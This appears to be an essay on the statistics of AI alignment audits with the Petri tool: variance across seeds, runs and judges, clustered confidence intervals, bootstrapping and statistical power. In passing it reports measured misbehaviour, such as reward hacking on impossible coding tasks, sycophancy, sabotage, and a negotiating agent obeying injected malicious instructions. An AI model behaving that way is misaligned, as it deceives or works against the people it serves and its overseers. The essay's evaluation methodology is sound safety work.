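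Astra succeeded in all five runs of a task that involved tidying a list of movie titles, but it took two to seven rounds of actions. In the longest run it entered a formula row by row, and in the shortest it filled the whole column at once. Runs can diverge early, as they did in the coding study, and still reach the same result if the model is good enough at the task to succeed in several ways.

This fits the *p*(1 − *p*) pattern. With the standard connection, Astra fully completed 42 of the tasks every time, six never, and only two on some runs but not others. The coding models had many more tasks that they solved only sometimes. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the five-fold test only on this relatively easy set, so the result doesn't show that newer models are steady in general. On a harder set of desktop tasks, Astra scored between 67% and 77% at different reasoning settings, so more of those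 tasks could have had different outcomes from run to run.

### What this means for Petri audits

The general pattern should carry over to Petri. A well-behaved target will get the lowest score on most seeds in most runs, just as Astra solved most of its tasks every time. Its average will be fairly steady, and most of the change between audits will come from a few seeds on which it sometimes misbehaves. Randomness at temperature 0 should carry over too, since it comes from how servers run language models rather than from the coding tasks.

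The exact sizes are less likely to carry over. A coding agent starts every attempt with the same problem and files. In Petri, the auditor invents much of the situation, so two runs of one seed can differ before the target writes anything. The simulated user in *MM-ToolSandBox* is closer to Petri's auditor, but it follows a script and is told not to add its own requests. Repeating a seed in Petri should therefore produce more variation than repeating a task in these benchmarks, although nobody seems to have measured how much more.

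The share of the variation that comes from rerunning also depends on how much the seeds differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) put 250 questions to three AI models five times each and counted the brands they recommended. Repeating a question to the same model accounted for only 16% of the variance, and the rest came from differences between the questions and between the models. With five versions of a single question about gifts, put to one model, the differences between versions were too small to measure reliably even with five repetitions of each. Similarly, rerunning would account for little of the variation in an audit with very diverse seeds, but much more in one whose seeds are all variations on one theme.

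Results for part of an audit will usually vary more between runs than the overall average. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested models that negotiate on a client's behalf, running 1,435 scenarios three times on each of two models. The client and the other party both followed fixed rules. The overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points across repetitions. But one model obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the other party's messages 57% of the time in one repetition, and 46% and 47% in the others. Only about a seventh of the scenarios contained such instructions. Scores on Petri's dimensions can vary in the same way when only a few seeds give the target an opportunity to show a behavior.

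Nobody appears to have published a repeat run of a whole Petri seed set with the same target, auditor and judge. The two runs per seed in Petri 2.0 used different auditors, so the difference between them reflects both chance and the change of auditor.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring how much results vary between runs in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to test coding agents for sycophancy, compliance with harmful instructions and reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. They tried two auditors with two targets, and usually ran each combination 20 times under each condition. The auditor had the same description of the behavior and the setting each time, so this was much like running one loosely worded seed 20 times. They found "substantial variability" in the scores under all conditions. One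 run got the lowest possible score only because the auditor had written its commands as ordinary text, which left the judge with no audit to review.

Changing the auditor or the information it received shifted scores in ways that rerunning the audit would not average out. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, reward hacking averaged 4.8 out of 10 for one target and 3.9 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the same two targets scored near the bottom of the scale. Giving the auditors records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark raised the reward hacking scores for all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving them only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark produced most of this increase.

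## How should a confidence interval for an audit score be computed?

An evaluator should usually average the scores for each seed and calculate the interval from those averages. An audit with 181 seeds then has 181 observations, no matter how many scores the judges gave. The interval accounts for both differences between seeds and chance within runs. It can still be too narrow when only a few seeds bring out the behavior, and other methods work better in that case.

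### Three sources of variance

A single score can differ from the audit's long-run average because of its seed, the course of the run or the judge's inconsistency. Each score is therefore a sum:

score = overall mean + seed effect + run effect + judge effect

Each effect averages zero in the long run, and its variance measures how widely it spreads around zero. The run effect excludes the judge's inconsistency, which has its own term.

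Suppose an audit has *S* seeds, runs each one *R* times and collects *J* judge scores per run. Its mean score then contains the average of *S* seed effects, *S* × *R* run effects and *S* × *R* × *J* judge effects. Averaging *n* independent effects divides their variance by *n*, and the variances of independent effects add up, so:

variance of the mean = between-seed variance / *S* + run variance / (*S* × *R*) + judge variance / (*S* × *R* × *J*)

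The standard error is the square root of this sum. Extra judge scores shrink only the last term and extra runs shrink the last two, but extra seeds shrink every term.

For example, suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 2 on the 1-to-10 scale, as in the earlier example with sixteen seeds, so their variance is 4. Suppose 1.6 of that variance comes from the seeds, 2.0 from the runs and 0.4 from the judge. These figures are invented, because nobody appears to have published such a breakdown for a Petri audit.

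| Design | Conversations | Standard error for situations like these | Standard error for these seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds, 1 run, 1 judge score | 100 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| 100 seeds, 1 run, 3 judge scores | 100 | 0.193 | 0.146 |
| 100 seeds, 5 runs, 1 judge score | 500 | 0.144 | 0.069 |
| 100 seeds, 20 runs, 1 judge score | 2,000 | 0.131 | 0.035 |
| 500 seeds, 1 run, 1 judge score | 500 | 0.089 | 0.069 |

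With 500 conversations, the standard error is 0.144 if the evaluator runs 100 seeds five times each, but 0.089 if they run 500 seeds once each. More runs of the same 100 seeds could not reduce it below 0.126, the square root of 1.6/100. The values in the last column are much smaller because they leave out the between-seed term.

### These seeds, or situations like them?

The sum should include the between-seed term if the claim is about situations like these 100 seeds, but not if it is only about those seeds.

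*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the second view into language-model evaluation. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, proposed treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. The test then measures an underlying skill, and the standard error shows how far the observed average could be from the super-population average. His variance formula has one term for the choice of questions and another for randomness in the answers. The audit formula adds a third term for the judge.

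The between-seed term usually makes up most of the variance once an audit has several runs per seed, because the other terms shrink as runs are added. In the table's example, its share is 40% with one run per seed, 77% with five and 93% with twenty. With only one run, it may not be the largest term. Miller gives the example of a test with right and wrong answers whose questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial. When each question is answered once, randomness in the answers contributes twice as much variance as the choice of questions. Answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

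Audits of well-behaved models probably look different, since most seeds give the same clean result every time. In the previous section's hypothetical audit, only 15 of the 100 seeds gave different results from run to run. Even with one run per seed, differences between seeds make up about two thirds of the variance in that audit. The standard error of the elicitation rate is 1.9 percentage points if the rate describes only those 100 seeds, and 3.3 points if it describes similar situations in general.

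Lowering the temperature would not help. Miller advises against it, partly because it can turn run variance into between-question variance, which repetition cannot reduce. Suppose a target's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the target always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

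Some claims are about a fixed list of questions or seeds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where the aim is to know the answers to exactly those questions. A developer might also want to know whether an update changed the results on its own seed set, or might care about one seed because it reproduces a real incident. For most tests, though, Wang argues that people care about the underlying ability, so the interval has to include the noise from the choice of questions.

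A fixed-seed interval requires at least two runs per seed. The evaluator calculates the variance of the scores within each seed, averages these variances across seeds, and divides the result by the total number of runs.

An audit can also fall between these cases, as when a developer runs a random 525 seeds from a library of 2,100 and wants to know the average for the whole library. Survey statisticians handle this with a finite-population correction, which multiplies the between-seed term by the share of the library that the audit left out, here 75%. If the audit runs the whole library, that share is zero and the term disappears, as it does for fixed seeds.

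### Nobody draws seeds at random

An obvious objection to Miller's approach is that people write and select seeds instead of drawing them at random. A guide to bootstrap intervals from the job-search company Indeed (2026) states the assumption that the inputs are a random sample from the target distribution and that any filtering only brings them closer to it. Petri's developers instead drop draft seeds that seem unlikely to produce an informative result. A seed that every model handles well is likely to be among the first dropped, even though it may represent a very common situation.

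I think the objection is right that the super-population is, at best, the collection of seeds that the same people might have written and kept if they had repeated the process. It can't be all the situations that a deployed model will meet, because nobody sampled from those. Indeed takes a similar view when it applies its method to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It treats the questions as a sample from a hypothetical set of similarly challenging problems "filtered the same way", so the interval measures sensitivity to the particular questions included. The results of *DMAIC-Bench* need a similar interpretation.

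*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on 15 multi-stage analysis cases and notes that its intervals describe variation across those cases, not across a wider population of vendors.

A reader who rejects even this modest super-population is left with the fixed-seed interval, which answers a narrower question. The wider interval still measures how much the result depends on the particular seeds. If it runs from 1 to 3, a few different seeds could easily have changed the conclusion, whatever population they came from.

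Seed selection can also make the interval too wide or too narrow. Petri's developers remove seeds that look redundant, which spreads the set more evenly over the topics than a random draw would and can make the interval too wide. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a small effect of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight code repositories gave slightly steadier scores than drawing 40 tasks at random, because only ten repositories had enough tasks, so each draw included nearly all of them. Seeds that are variations on one idea can make the interval too narrow, because they add less information than their number suggests.

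### What 1,086 scores are worth

Treating every score as independent is probably the easiest way to get an interval that is too narrow. Suppose four seeds have two scores each: 1 and 1, 1 and 1, 1 and 3, and 5 and 7. The mean is 2.5, and applying the ordinary formula to all eight scores gives a standard error of 0.82. But the 5 and the 7 come from the same seed, and a different set of seeds might not have included one like it. Averaging the scores within each seed first gives 1, 1, 2 and 6, with a standard error of 1.19.

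Miller recommends this averaging when a test repeats each question. When the questions themselves come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, he recommends a clustered standard error. In an audit, each seed's scores form a cluster, and the formula is:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*s*ᵢ − mean)(*s*ⱼ − mean) over all pairs of different scores from the same seed

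Here *n* is the total number of scores, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If two scores from one seed are both above the mean or both below it, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive and the standard error grows. If scores from the same seed are unrelated, these products tend to cancel. With many seeds and the same number of scores for each, the formula gives almost the same result as averaging by seed.

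The size of the correction depends on the average correlation between scores from the same seed, written *ρ*, and on the number of scores per seed, *m*. Clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Petri 2.0 has 1,086 scores per target on each dimension, but they come from 181 seeds with six scores each. If scores from the same seed have a correlation of 0.6, which is an assumption, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, and the 1,086 scores estimate the mean only as precisely as about 271 independent ones would. Interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a 95% interval that ignores the clustering would be half as wide as it should be and would contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

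The invented variances from the table give the same correlation. Six scores form 15 pairs. In six pairs, two judges scored the same transcript, so the scores share both the seed effect and the run effect, and their correlation is (1.6 + 2.0)/4 = 0.9. The other nine pairs come from different transcripts and share only the seed effect, so their correlation is 1.6/4 = 0.4. The average over all 15 pairs is 0.6. This calculation ignores any lasting differences between the two auditors or among the three judges.

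With these figures, the correct standard error, computed from the 181 seed averages, is 0.121. Treating all 1,086 scores as independent gives 0.061. Averaging the judges' scores first and treating the 362 transcripts as independent gives 0.102, which is much closer but still too small.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated Petri 2.0's published intervals, so they could be based on 1,086 observations, 362 or 181. If it used all 1,086, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 with a real correlation of 0.2, 2 with a correlation of 0.6, and at most 2.4.

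According to Meridian Labs, Petri's setting for repeated runs avoids the mistake by averaging each seed's scores by default. An evaluator who uses several auditors or judges still has to combine the scores for each seed.

### How much clustering matters in practice

The effect of clustering on the standard error varies a lot between tests. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.9 times on MGSM, which translates the same math problems into several languages. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.1 times the ordinary one.

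Qiu shows that a confidence interval can be much too narrow if it ignores similarities between test questions. His main example is GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a math problem from one template by changing the names and numbers. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in how often the tested model solved a problem. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, each from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. When he drew ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

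On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the repository a task came from explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. The correlation between scores from the same Petri seed should be closer to that in GSM-Symbolic, since the scores share a whole scenario and some share a transcript. But the auditor makes up details as it goes, so two audits from one seed can differ more than two questions from one math template, and the correlation could well be lower than three quarters.

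A cluster should sometimes contain more than one seed. In the coding audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, each rephrased seed should share a cluster with its original if the claim is about situations like those in the seeds, so the 24 seeds form twelve clusters.

With so few clusters, even the corrected methods become unreliable. *DMAIC-Bench* simulated data like its own and found that a common bootstrap interval contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. An interval based on the *t*-distribution, which uses a larger multiplier when there are few clusters (2.20 instead of 1.96 for 12), contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

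In more extreme cases, the correlation can't be estimated reliably from the sample itself. When Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from two repositories, a bootstrap over repositories produced intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository, the intervals never contained it, because there was no second repository to compare with. Qiu got much better coverage, between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores on these concentrated designs, by estimating the correlation from earlier data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. An evaluator who can run only a few seeds could do the same with the correlation from a larger, earlier audit, provided that the new seeds and targets are similar to those in that audit.

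### Small numbers of seeds and hits

The usual multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. How many observations are needed depends on the data. An elicitation rate near zero is difficult because a handful of seeds determine the whole result.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of yes-or-no results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, they fell further short of 95%.

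The formula also produces impossible intervals. If a model never shows the behavior, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the audit had proved that the behavior never happens. If the model shows it only once or twice, the interval can extend below zero.

For yes-or-no results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. The normal formula estimates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method instead asks which true rates are compatible with the observed one, and uses each candidate rate to calculate its own standard error. If *p* is the observed rate, *N* the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

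[*p* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

The calculation of the Bayesian interval starts with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *h* hits in *N* seeds, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *h*, 1 + *N* − *h*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

Suppose an audit runs 111 seeds once each and two of them reach the threshold, a rate of 1.8%.

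| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal formula | −0.7% to 4.3% |
| Bootstrap over seeds | 0% to 4.5% |
| Wilson | 0.5% to 6.3% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0.6% to 6.3% |

For a result of two of 111, the normal formula gives an interval that includes impossible negative rates and excludes a quite plausible rate of 5%. The formula estimates scatter from the observed rate of 1.8%, but a true rate of 5% would produce more. The bootstrap has a similar problem because it only resamples the observed results. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which uses bootstrap intervals for audits of code, warns that they may be too narrow for rates below about 10%. It gives counts of five or fewer simply as counts, which is often the clearest way to report such results.

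The basic forms of the two recommended intervals don't account for repeated runs of the same seed. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, and with small amounts of data, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups reached the right coverage, while the ordinary and clustered normal formulas did not. In an audit, this model assumes that each seed has its own hit rate and that these rates vary around an overall rate. A program draws many possible values for the overall rate and the amount of variation, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the hits observed for each seed. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates.

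A cruder solution is to use Wilson's formula with the number of seeds as *N*, even if there were more runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for rates based on 670 responses to 52 prompts, because the researchers had not kept the individual judgments. For a rate of 10%, the interval is 4.4% to 21.1% with *N* = 52, compared with 8% to 12.5% with *N* = 670. The wider interval is deliberately cautious because it assumes that repeated responses to a prompt do not reduce the noise, but a reader can calculate it from a published rate and the number of seeds.

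### A bootstrap that resamples whole seeds

For an average score on the 1-to-10 scale, Wilson's formula doesn't apply. An evaluator can use the seed averages with a *t* multiplier, or estimate the interval by resampling the data, a method called the bootstrap. For an audit with 181 seeds, the steps are:

1. Group all the scores by seed, including every run and every judge.
2. Draw 181 seeds at random from the 181, putting each one back after drawing it. Some seeds will appear several times, and about a third won't appear at all.
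3. Keep all the scores of each drawn seed together, and calculate the overall mean.
4. Repeat the drawing and averaging 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 means and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Each draw simulates an audit with a different seed set, using the existing seeds to represent those that someone might have written. Run and judge noise needs no separate step, because each seed's scores already contain it.

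Resampling the runs within each input, in addition to the inputs themselves, makes the interval too wide. Indeed compared several versions of the bootstrap on a simulated classifier that was right 70% of the time. With 200 inputs and five runs of each, resampling whole inputs gave intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Also resampling the runs raised this to 98.9% and made the intervals about 30% wider, because it counted the noise within inputs roughly twice. Using one randomly chosen run per input made the intervals more than twice as wide, and all of them contained the true accuracy.

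The worst version combined the five runs of each input into a majority answer. Its intervals never contained the true accuracy, because a majority vote is right more often than a single answer. Even with three runs, a model that is right 70% of the time will have a correct majority 78% of the time. An audit can go wrong in the same way. Petri lets an evaluator keep the highest score from each seed's runs instead of the mean. This may be useful for finding problems, but the highest score measures something different from the average and tends to rise with the number of runs.

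Indeed's bootstrap results look better than those of Bowyer and colleagues, who found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Indeed used at least 100 inputs and tested only one accuracy, 70%, which is far from either end of the scale. Bowyer and colleagues used as few as three questions and included rates near 0% and 100%. An audit of a well-behaved model may have plenty of seeds, but if most scores are 1, its results are closer to those extreme rates than to Indeed's 70%. If three or four seeds account for most of the mean, neither the bootstrap nor the *t* interval is very reliable, and the evaluator should report those seeds' scores separately.

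When the seed averages are less lopsided, the choice of method hardly matters. In Indeed's simulations, intervals computed by applying the normal formula to the averages for each input contained the true value 94.7% of the time and were almost the same width as the bootstrap intervals. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for medians and other statistics that have no convenient formula.

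### Error bars from repeated audits

Many published error bars come from repeating a test a few times and calculating the standard deviation of the results. The standard deviation measures how much the repetitions vary, but it can't replace a confidence interval over seeds.

Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 seeds three times, with the invented variances from before. The between-seed variance doesn't affect the spread of the three means, because every repetition uses the same seeds. Their standard deviation should be about 0.15, and it would stay near 0.15 with thirty repetitions, because it measures how much the mean varies from one repetition to the next. The 95% interval for the average score across situations like these would extend about 0.30 to either side of the overall mean. More repetitions would narrow it, but never to less than about 0.25 on either side.

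The difference is clearest when the runs have no randomness. Wang imagines two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. If both always give the same answers, repeating the test will always give 50 and 52, with a standard deviation of zero. But a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's score would vary by about five points between sets.

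Even for these seeds alone, a 95% interval based only on the three means needs a multiplier of 4.30, which gives about ±0.38 in this example. Using the individual seeds' scores gives 200 independent comparisons between runs instead of two and narrows the interval to about ±0.18.

Bloom's error bars show the spread of single suites, not a 95% confidence interval for the average. They include some between-scenario variance because each suite may contain new scenarios.

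Charts often don't make clear which kind of error bar they show. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, found that most developers who showed error bars used one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, and a 95% bar is roughly twice as long. Arawjo also cites an Anthropic chart whose error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems", with no confidence level stated. If this means that Anthropic resampled the answers but kept the problems fixed, the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

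*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) avoids this confusion by showing the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For each setting, the researchers drew the audit data eight times and trained a small classifier eight times on each draw, giving 64 results. One band is a 95% confidence interval computed from the eight per-draw averages. The other shows one standard deviation across repeated training on the same data. Treating all 64 results as independent would have narrowed the confidence interval by a factor of 2.1 in the median setting.

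## How large a difference can about a hundred seeds detect?

With about a hundred seeds, a comparison of two models can reliably detect a difference of about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, if scores vary by a plausible amount. This is enough to distinguish the best and worst models in Petri's first comparison, but not models whose averages were a few hundredths apart. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take thousands of seeds.

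### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test will find a statistically significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. An audit with 30% power to detect a difference will miss it in seven out of ten repetitions. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, and the minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that an audit can detect with that power.

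Suppose an evaluator runs two targets on the same *S* seeds, subtracts one target's score from the other's for each seed, and averages the *S* differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, their average has a standard error of *s*/√*S*. The average is significant at the usual 5% threshold if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives only 50% power, because chance will push the observed average below the threshold as often as above it. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, since a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Adding the two gives:

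minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/√*S* = 2.8 × *s*/√*S*

With 100 seeds, the smallest difference an audit can reliably detect is 0.28 standard deviations of the per-seed differences, whatever the scoring scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives the same figure for its comparisons of 100 pairs (and 0.48 after correcting for the many comparisons among 37 models). In that work, changing a simulated person's education had an effect of 0.59 standard deviations, which 100 pairs were more than enough to detect. Changing the person's gender had an effect of only 0.12, which would take about 540 pairs to detect reliably.

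*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked a version of this formula on three pairs of models from a public leaderboard. It resampled the models' real results 1,000 times, using the number of questions the formula called for, and found a power within about three percentage points of 80%.

A result can be statistically significant even when the sample was too small to detect the difference reliably. On the benchmark HellaSwag, Kotawala found a difference of 0.46 percentage points between two models over 10,042 questions, with a *p*-value of 0.049 on one standard significance test, just under the 5% threshold. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

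### What pairing removes

Pairing helps when both targets tend to score high on the same seeds and low on the same seeds. Suppose one target scores 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on four seeds, and the other scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each target's scores vary a lot, but the difference is 0.1 on every seed. An unpaired comparison would count the variation between seeds as uncertainty and give a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the difference. A paired comparison removes this variation completely and gives a standard error of 0.

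In general, the variance of the per-seed differences is:

*s*² = *s*_A² + *s*_B² − 2*ρ* × *s*_A × *s*_B

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the standard deviations of the two targets' scores, and *ρ* is the correlation between their scores across seeds. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. If the two standard deviations are equal, an unpaired comparison needs 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as many seeds as a paired one, so pairing halves the number of seeds needed when the correlation is 0.5. In the 40 leaderboard comparisons that Kotawala examined, the median reduction was a factor of 2.15.

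Pairing can't remove the variation from seeds on which the targets truly differ. One target might flatter users but refuse to sabotage anything, while another does the reverse. Even though both ran on every seed, the average difference between them depends on how many seeds test flattery and how many test sabotage. Run noise also remains, because each target has its own conversation with the auditor and the noise in the two conversations doesn't cancel out.

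Pairing probably helps less in Petri than on a leaderboard, where every model gets identical questions. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that a pairing is valid only if both systems receive the same task in the same state. She rejected one of her own planned comparisons because one system would have worked on a modified copy of the code. Two Petri targets share a seed, but the auditor invents many of the details separately for each. An evaluator can still pair the scores by seed if the auditor, judge and settings are the same for both targets. This cancels the effect of a difficult topic, but not that of a deadline the auditor mentioned to only one target.

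An evaluator who has the individual scores doesn't need to estimate the correlation separately, because the standard deviation of the paired differences already reflects it. A chart of averages doesn't show this information, so Miller recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models' scores. With the correlation, a reader can calculate the paired standard error from the two models' separate standard errors.

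### An example with assumed values

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds. The variance of the differences is then 0.0625 + 0.0625 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, so their standard deviation is also 0.25. With 111 seeds, the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.25/√111, or about 0.066.

| Seeds, one run each | Detectable difference, paired | Detectable difference, unpaired | Power for a true gap of 0.01 | Power for 0.02 | Power for 0.05 |
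|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.066 | 0.094 | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| 181 | 0.052 | 0.074 | 8% | 19% | 77% |
| 1,450 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 33% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 4,900 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The first three rows use the seed counts of the Petri pilot, Petri 2.0 and the Claude Sonnet 5 audit. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds, so 13 times as many seeds make it only about 3.6 times smaller. On the system cards' 1-to-10 scale, the detectable differences are nine times as large, or about 0.6 points with 111 seeds and 0.17 points with 1,450.

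In Anthropic's pilot, average scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. That gap is more than four times the detectable difference, so 111 seeds should be enough to detect it. They are not enough to distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.5 from GPT-5, which had nearly the same score. If the true gap between those two models were 0.01, an audit of this size would detect it only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would show a difference between two identical models.

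The figure of 0.066 doesn't apply to every dimension, so an evaluator needs to calculate the detectable gap separately for each one. Average sycophancy scores in the pilot were all below 0.04, and scores that are nearly all close to zero can't have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the per-seed differences in sycophancy had a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, 111 seeds could detect a gap of about 0.013.

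### How realistic is the assumed variation?

Anthropic's public Petri comparisons include averages and error bars but not the standard deviation of the per-seed differences. That can be roughly estimated from *Alignment Forecasting*, which compared GPT-4.1 with fine-tuned versions of it on 1,500 shared seeds, using GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Its intervals imply that the per-seed differences from the original model had a standard deviation of about 1.8 to 2.3 points on the 1-to-10 scale. That is 0.20 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, close to the assumed value.

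This estimate comes from one dimension, Petri's overall rating of how concerning a transcript is, and from versions of one model. The gap between two models from different developers might vary more from seed to seed, which would make the smallest detectable difference larger.

Those 1,500 seeds are clustered into 15 kinds of failure, which limits the differences they can detect because fine-tuning affected some kinds more than others. The model trained on data from the researchers' own filter scored 0.09 points higher than the original model, with a 95% interval of −0.20 to +0.40 after allowing for clustering. An interval that wide implies a minimum detectable difference of about 0.43 points, or 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. For a claim about other kinds of failure, the 1,500 seeds were therefore only as informative as about 140 to 220 independent ones.

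The comparison between that filter and discarding half the data was more precise, probably because the two fine-tuned models responded similarly to the various kinds of failure. Its interval implies a minimum detectable difference of about 0.17 points. So two comparisons in the same audit can differ in precision by a factor of more than two, even with the same seeds.

### Yes-or-no outcomes need more seeds

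An elicitation rate usually needs more data than an average score. Suppose one model shows a behavior in 5% of runs and another in 10%. With 111 unpaired runs per model, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)/111] = 0.035

The true difference of 0.05 is only 1.42 standard errors, so the power is about 29%. An evaluator would miss a doubling of the rate about 70% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 430 runs per model.

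Running both models on the same 111 seeds increases the power, to about 50% by the usual formula if the yes-or-no results have a correlation of 0.5. But that formula is too optimistic here, because very few seeds affect the result. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the seeds on which the models differ. In this example, only the worse model would show the behavior on about seven seeds, and only the better model on one or two. A split of seven to one has an exact *p*-value of 0.07, which isn't significant. The power of the exact test is about 36%.

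Detecting changes in rare behaviors requires much larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a drop in a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test. None of the eight safety test suites it examined had 80% power to detect this drop, with power ranging from about 15% for a suite with 250 prompts to 59% for one with 2,100. Half of the suites were large enough to detect a drop from 8% to 4%.

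Converting a detailed score into a yes or no discards information, which is partly why detecting a difference takes so many seeds. If the threshold is 7, a transcript that scores 6 counts the same as one that scores 1. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports a similar effect when comparing agents with and without memory in a simple game world, training each kind many times. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in the agents' average score takes 43 training runs of each kind, while detecting a five-point difference in the share of agents that learned a particular task takes 369.

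An evaluator may still want the elicitation rate, because a few severe failures can matter more than many mild ones. In that case, the evaluator should choose the number of seeds needed to detect a difference in the rate rather than in the average score.

### More seeds or more repeats?

New seeds improve a comparison more than the same number of repeated runs, as they do for a single model's average. Suppose that 0.04 of the assumed 0.0625 variance comes from true differences between the models that vary from seed to seed, and the remaining 0.0225 comes from run and judge noise. Running each seed *R* times divides only the noise by *R*:

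variance of the average difference = (0.04 + 0.0225/*R*)/*S*

| Design | Conversations per model | Detectable difference | Standard error, compared with 111 single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 seeds, 1 run | 111 | 0.066 | – |
| 111 seeds, 2 runs | 222 | 0.060 | 9% smaller |
| 222 seeds, 1 run | 222 | 0.047 | 29% smaller |
| 111 seeds, 5 runs | 555 | 0.056 | 16% smaller |
| 555 seeds, 1 run | 555 | 0.030 | 55% smaller |

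Even unlimited repeats of the 111 seeds could not bring the detectable difference below 0.053. Repeats also had a limited effect in *Memory or a Clock?*, where testing each trained game agent three times instead of once reduced the number of training runs needed only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between the agents.

Repeats help more when run noise makes up most of the variance. In an example by Miller that also uses assumed values, answering each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Using ten times as many questions, each answered once, would reduce it to about 4.2 points.

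This comparison assumes that a new seed costs no more than another run of an old one. In practice, someone has to write the seed, try it out and read some transcripts, while a repeat costs only computing time. Let *c*_seed be the cost of preparing a new seed and *c*_run the cost of running it once on both models. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average difference is proportional to:

(between-seed variance + run variance/*R*) × (*c*_seed + *R* × *c*_run)

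This product is smallest when:

*R* = √[(*c*_seed/*c*_run) × (run variance/between-seed variance)]

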